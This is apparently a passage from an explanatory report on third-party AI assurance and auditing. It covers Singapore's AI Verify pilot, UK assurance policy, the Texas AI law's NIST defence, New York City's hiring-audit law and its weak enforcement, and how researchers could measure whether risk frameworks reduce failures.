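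The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for certified agents. This gives it a financial reason to care about failures, since insurers lose money when an agent causes a costly accident, but it sells more policies when more agents pass. An insurer also has little reason to worry about households that never find out they missed a benefit, because those households will not make a claim.

The Singapore government launched AI Verify, a testing framework with free software, in 2022. Organisations use it to assess themselves against 11 principles, such as transparency, fairness and human oversight. The software runs technical tests for fairness, robustness and explainability, and the organisation documents its processes for the other principles. The original tools suited conventional models, such as a program that scores loan applications. Singapore added Project Moonshot, a separate toolkit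 for language models, in 2024.

AI Verify sets no pass mark and does not guarantee that a system is safe. A report that a developer produces with it is best understood as a declaration with test results attached. Such a report is still more useful than a declaration alone, because another organisation with the same model and data could run the same software and compare the results.

### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

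In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, began a pilot to find out how outside testing of generative AI applications works in practice. They matched 17 organisations using such applications, in fields including health care and finance, with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair decided which risks mattered for its application and how to test for them. The organisers published the lessons in May.

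Deciding what to test took more effort than many participants had expected, because the important risks depended on the setting. A benefit adviser and a bank's research tool can both produce made-up facts, but the resulting harms differ and require different evidence to detect.

Most participants had no suitable test data ready, so they had to write realistic cases or generate them with a language model and have people check them. The town would have to do the same for its cases about fruit pickers.

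Testers also learned more from examining the steps inside an application than from reading its final answers, which is another reason to give them access to the logs. Many testers used language models to mark the answers. The organisers thought this was often necessary, but that the models needed careful instructions and people had to check the marking regularly.

The pilot is good evidence about the obstacles testers face. It can't show whether outside testing made the applications safer, because the participants volunteered and there was no comparison group. The pairs also used different tests, so readers can't use the results to rank the products or the testing firms. In July 2025, IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

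### Who assures the assurers? UK policy

The British government has tried to build a market for AI assurance, its term for measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. In 2024 it counted 524 companies in Britain that supplied such services. Buyers have trouble telling good suppliers from bad ones, since anyone can offer an "AI audit" and there is no agreed qualification.

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in September 2025, considered several remedies. The government chose to begin with individual assessors because it judged that the standards underlying accreditation of firms or certification of their methods were not yet mature enough. A group of professional bodies and other organisations would draw up a voluntary code of ethics for assessors and a description of the skills they need,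 as a step towards professional certification. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

This order makes sense because an accreditation body checks an assessor against a standard, and a premature standard would lead every assessor to miss the same problems. But for now it leaves buyers with little help. A council that hires an assurance firm should ask who will do the testing, what systems they have tested before and what access they will need. The roadmap also identified limited access to information as a barrier to good assurance, which is another reason to settle access in the contract with the developer.

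### What following guidance is worth in law

Following NIST's voluntary framework can affect a legal case. The clearest example is the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026. The law prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

Under the law, a defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including feedback, adversarial testing, or following a state agency's guidelines. It can also rely on an internal review, provided that it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework. NIST's guidance therefore matters mainly to a firm that finds the problem through its own review, although people often describe the law as a safe harbour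 for firms that follow NIST.

Suppose a Texas developer's internal review finds that an engineer deliberately set a housing assistant to discourage applicants of one nationality. The developer may have a defence if it has followed the NIST profile. If it has not, discovering the fault through internal review would not protect it, though discovering it through red teaming could. An ordinary wrong answer about a deadline would probably not break this law, because the main prohibitions depend on intent.

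The defence sensibly rewards firms for looking for violations, but its weak point is the phrase "substantially complies". The profile sets no threshold for compliance, so a court will have to decide how many of the suggested actions are enough. Until one does, a developer's best protection is a dated record of which actions it took and why it omitted the others.

In ordinary negligence cases in the United States, following common practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. The court held the owner liable even though few tugs carried radios at the time, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same logic, a court might find a developer negligent for testing its assistant poorly, even if its competitors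 tested theirs no better.

The EU's presumption of conformity is stronger than either because it applies to the legal requirement itself, but an authority can rebut it with evidence. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, an authority can also order the provider of a compliant system to address any risk the system still presents to health, safety or fundamental rights.

### Do certificates reward paperwork?

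Critics charge that certification teaches firms to produce documents. In the most serious precedent, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not inspect the firm's business records or have the implants examined. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

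The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies, which certify medical devices, had no general duty under the law then in force to make surprise visits, examine devices or inspect business records. They did have to act on signs of a fault. The EU has since tightened its rules, and notified bodies must now make at least one unannounced visit every five years and test product samples. ISO/IEC 42001 has no comparable requirement for AI, so a developer that wanted to deceive its auditors would have a good chance of succeeding.

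Few developers are frauds, however, and defenders of process audits can reasonably argue that audits catch ordinary lapses that product tests can't. A product test can't show that the developer skipped the regression test in August or that nobody has repeated the second-language questions since the model changed. An auditor who asks for those records will notice that they are missing. A town about to sign a three-year contract has reason to care whether the developer will keep testing.

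The reply depends on auditors reporting what they find, but firms usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason not to. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with factories that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories reduced their pollution.

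Pollution is easier to measure than the quality of an AI developer's procedures, so the size of the effect may differ for AI audits. But the incentive is the same. Councils that shared the cost of testing could change it by choosing the developer's auditor and asking the auditor to rerun some of the tests.

A single town probably can't arrange that, but it can ask the vendor for the latest audit report as well as the certificate, and read which nonconformities the auditors found and how the developer corrected them. The town would learn more about the developer from a report that records two missed regression tests and a working fix than from the certificate alone.

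## What studies of actual practice have found

Advice on testing protects people only if organisations follow it and following it prevents failures. Researchers and public auditors have gathered a fair amount of evidence on whether organisations follow this advice, most of it from New York City and US government agencies. They know much less about whether doing so prevents failures.

### New York City's hiring law

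Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get a yearly independent audit of certain software that helps them decide whom to hire or promote. The auditor compares how the software treats applicants of each sex, race and ethnic group. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. Outsiders can therefore look for evidence that a company did the required audit, which they can rarely do when guidance is voluntary.

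For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for these documents in October and November 2023. The students posed as job seekers and checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The employers were chosen at random from a list made up largely of firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to lower-paid work. Charitable foundations, including the Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations, funded part of the research.

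Only 18 of the 391 employers (5%) had posted an audit, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to applicants. A missing document does not prove that an employer broke the law, because Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations, and only some of them would be breaches.

| Why the students found nothing | Would this be a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer doesn't use such software | No |
| It uses the software but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the software |
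| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its software | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the software |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it | Yes |
| It sends the notice to applicants by email or post | No |
| It posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, since the audit must be in a conspicuous place |

The third explanation matters most because the law gives employers so much discretion. It covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a manager's. Two employers could therefore use the same program to rank applicants, and only one of them would need an audit. Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

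The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used software covered by the law, which nobody outside the companies knows. If 20 did, 18 audits would mean that 90% had complied, but if 200 did, the rate would be 9%. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether an employer has broken the law or never had to follow it.

One firm replied that it used hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for New York jobs because of the law, a change that left no document for the students to find.

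### What the published audits contained

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a program advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators may investigate ratios below 0.8 as possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and still comply.

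Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers also had a reason to hide bad results, since a published ratio of 0.6 could help an applicant sue. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fell below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), from three universities and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning group, made a larger collection in *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours finding every audit they could up to November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Of the 25 reports from 2023, only 13 had a successor in 2024, although the law requires a new audit each year if the employer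 still uses the software.

In this collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is closer to the earlier result than it looks, because a full audit can report 23 ratios, one for each sex, each of seven racial or ethnic groups and each combination. If 9 in 386 ratios were low and the low ones occurred at random, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one.

Missing data makes the ratios less certain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the program above also assessed 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women, the ratio for women would fall to 0.67 if the program rejected them all and rise to 1 if it advanced them all. Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for each audit that gave the number of unknown applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they replaced the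 extreme assumption that every unknown applicant belongs to one group with the assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure was 28%.

Some of the audits hardly tested the software. The law allows an auditor to use invented test data if there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that contains few or none of its own applicants. A reader of that audit would learn little about how the software treats the company's own applicants, much like a hospital that had only Epic's published figures for the sepsis model and no results from its own patients.

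### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, the state's public auditor, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), state auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

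The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the department took the 32 names from the work of Cornell and the ACLU, which listed companies known to have published an audit. The review could therefore find flaws in published audits, but not companies that had failed to publish one. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and so gains if employers expect stricter enforcement. DCI produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

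The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Without those steps, it has little basis for saying that violations are rare, because rejected applicants seldom know that a program assessed them.

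The department may now be changing. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a new commissioner, more staff and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making was an early priority. The alert advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks about them.

### Reviews of government agencies

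Auditors have found that public agencies, which write many of the rules on AI, are often slow to follow such rules themselves. In April 2025, the same state comptroller reported on four New York State agencies, including the prisons and motor vehicles departments. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* reports that each agency took its own approach to oversight, and lists the main problems as no inventory, limited training and inadequate safeguards. BABL AI sells AI audits, but Government Technology, a trade magazine, also reported that the state's auditors found too little central guidance and oversight. In August 2026, City & State (2026) reported that New York City still relied on its own agencies to disclose which AI tools they used.

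US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to implement minimum practices, such as testing before deployment, for high-impact uses of AI. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, some were still working on them, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely. Others had reclassified some of their uses. FedScoop relied on what the agencies told it, so this is weaker evidence than an audit.

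Reclassification can be legitimate, because an agency may realise that a program has less influence than it first thought. But it gives agencies much the same freedom that employers have in New York. In August, the government's personnel office told agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). An agency that agrees can skip the minimum practices for a program that ranks applicants. An outsider who finds no test results then can't tell whether the agency broke the rules or decided they didn't apply.

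The Small Business Administration has had trouble with an earlier step, publishing an inventory of its AI uses. Federal law requires agencies to do this, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the agency did so only in spring 2026, FedScoop reported. It had used AI since at least 2021, when it deployed a tool to detect fraud in pandemic loans. In September, the agency's inspector general called for an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

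GAO found that the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, such as which testing terms to put in a contract. Officials said their agencies' policies didn't require it. If one department discovers that a vendor's test data was too easy, another may buy the same product without knowing about the problem.

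Staff shortages can undermine safeguards that look sound on paper. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an IT official at the Department of Agriculture who doubts that the department can keep people checking its AI. The benefit assistant's main safeguard would fail in the same way if the council lost the advisers who check the assistant's answers.

### Evidence about private companies

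Except under New York's hiring law, private companies rarely have to publish their test records, so researchers must rely on indirect signs that a company has adopted a standard or framework. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) suggests several, including downloads, citations, surveys and checks of what companies publish.

Each of these signs can mislead. A thousand downloads may include some by students and consultants who never build a product. A company could tell a survey that it "uses" the NIST framework after adopting only a few of its outcomes, and firms that have done nothing may be less likely to reply. Only 26 employers answered the follow-up questions in the Cornell study, so their answers can't represent all 391.

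A better survey would ask for specifics, such as the date of the last test in real conditions and the number of faults it revealed, and then ask a random sample of firms to show the record. If 70 of 100 firms reported a test in the past year but only 12 of 30 could produce the results, the researchers would know not to trust the 70% figure. Firms that sell compliance software could run such a survey, but they profit from alarming results, so a university or public auditor would be more credible.

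### Do organisations that follow the guidance have fewer failures?

Nobody has good evidence that adopting an AI risk management framework or standard leads to fewer failures. In a report written under contract to NIST, Lane, an emeritus professor at New York University, found very little research on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals. Lane describes the literature for emerging technologies such as AI as "scarce or nonexistent".

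The studies of medical device recalls come closest to measuring the effect of a framework, but they compare devices with and without a reported clinical study, rather than companies with and without a framework. NIST's ARIA pilot was a trial of testing methods and couldn't show whether testing made the applications safer in use.

The lack of evidence doesn't show that frameworks fail. Testing can reveal faults, as when eleven residents misread the assistant's deadline. It is less clear how many more faults organisations find and fix because they follow a framework, since a sensible developer would run some tests without one.

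To measure that difference, Lane says, researchers need a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the standard. Nobody can observe this directly, so they estimate it from a comparison group. For example, researchers could compare the rate of wrong refusals by benefit assistants at 20 councils that adopt the NIST framework and 20 that don't, both before adoption and a year after.

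| Councils | Before | After | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the framework | 2.0% | 1.2% | −0.8 |
| Did not adopt it | 2.4% | 1.9% | −0.5 |

The framework cannot be credited with the adopters' whole fall of 0.8 points, since the other councils also improved, perhaps because language models got better that year. The difference of 0.7 points between the two groups at the end is also too large an estimate, because the adopters were already 0.4 points better before they adopted the framework. Researchers call this self-selection, meaning that careful organisations are more likely to adopt frameworks and would have fewer failures even without them.

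A method called difference in differences deals with part of the problem by subtracting one group's change from the other's. Here, 0.8 minus 0.5 leaves an effect of 0.3 points, less than half of either simpler estimate. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the framework, which would be wrong if the adopters had also hired more benefits officers that year.

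Random assignment is a stronger design. Researchers could recruit 40 councils that want to adopt the framework and draw lots to decide which 20 get help with it now and which 20 wait a year. All 40 would be keen, so enthusiasm couldn't explain a difference between the groups. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat shows that researchers can randomise this kind of oversight. Where they can't, they might use a legal cut-off. For example, if a government required the framework only in towns with more than 50,000 people, researchers could compare towns just above and just below that size.

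Lane warns that randomised trials can be very expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong refusals from 2.0% to 1.7%, researchers would need to check about 32,000 answers to eligible residents in each group. If two officers each spent three minutes on every answer, the marking would take 6,400 hours in total. Councils that already mark answers for monitoring could supply much of this data at little extra cost. Because councils differ, researchers would probably also need more than 20 councils in each group, however many answers they marked.

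### Choosing the outcome to measure

Even a randomised study could give the wrong answer if it counted reported incidents, because an organisation that follows the guidance will look harder for them. Suppose the councils with the framework harm 40 residents and discover half of the cases, while the others harm 60 and discover a fifth. The first group would report 20 incidents and the second 12, so the framework would appear to increase harm even though it had reduced it by a third. The same outside officers should therefore mark a random sample of answers from every council, without knowing which group each answer came from.

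Lane says that counting activities and documents isn't enough to measure a standard's effect, though test plans and trained staff would be easier to count. New York City has, at least in principle, a yearly count of bias audits, but Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from the audits whether the law has reduced discrimination. Employers choose whether they are covered, unfavourable audits may stay hidden, and the city keeps no central collection. Gerchick and colleagues found that some employers had erased an old audit by posting a new one at the same web address.

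Both groups of researchers recommend a public repository of audits in a standard format. Wright and colleagues would also require an audit of any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the score. These changes would help researchers as well as job seekers, because a study of outcomes needs a reliable list of who did the tests.

Time is another difficulty. Lane notes that investments in agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off. Effects on AI products may appear sooner, but the products also change faster. By the time a three-year study of the benefit assistant ended, the developer might have replaced the language model six times and NIST might have revised the framework. A result from housing benefit also might not apply to hiring or medicine.

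### The burden on practitioners

Some organisations may fail to follow the guidance because there is too much of it. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy centre at Georgetown University, collected 52 documents on AI governance, safety and security. These contained 7,741 recommendations, which the researchers reduced to 258 by merging those that overlapped. Someone who read all 52 documents would meet each idea about 30 times on average, often in different words.

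The shorter list still didn't explain how to do the work. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) added a guide that draws on more than 1,200 papers, reports and other resources. The guide's steps are sorted by stage of adoption, level of the organisation and the team likely to do them, so a council's purchasing officer could go to the steps on acquiring a system without reading those on securing a model's training data.

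They identify five problems with existing guidance: there is too much of it, sources overlap and sometimes conflict, the language is hard to follow, practical detail is missing, and the same advice is meant to fit every organisation. Their guide mainly addresses the missing detail, and they acknowledge that it remains general. The council would still have to work out for itself that it should test questions about lodgers and irregular incomes.

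By a rough calculation, a council officer who spent one hour on each of the 1,200 resources would need about eight months of full-time work to read them. Spending four hours on each of the 258 recommendations, to decide whether it applied and what to do about it, would take more than 1,000 hours. A bank can give that job to a department, but a small town may have only one person for it, who also manages the website. This makes self-selection worse, because the organisations that adopt the guidance will tend to be those with money and staff to spare.

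Crichton and colleagues counted documents and recommendations, which suggests a heavy burden, but they didn't measure hours of work. They also didn't show that a better guide leads to better testing. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning 30 councils to receive the original NIST documents and another 30 to receive a ten-page version written for benefits services. After three months, officers who didn't know which version each council had received could count how many councils had tested their assistant with real residents and how many had found a fault.
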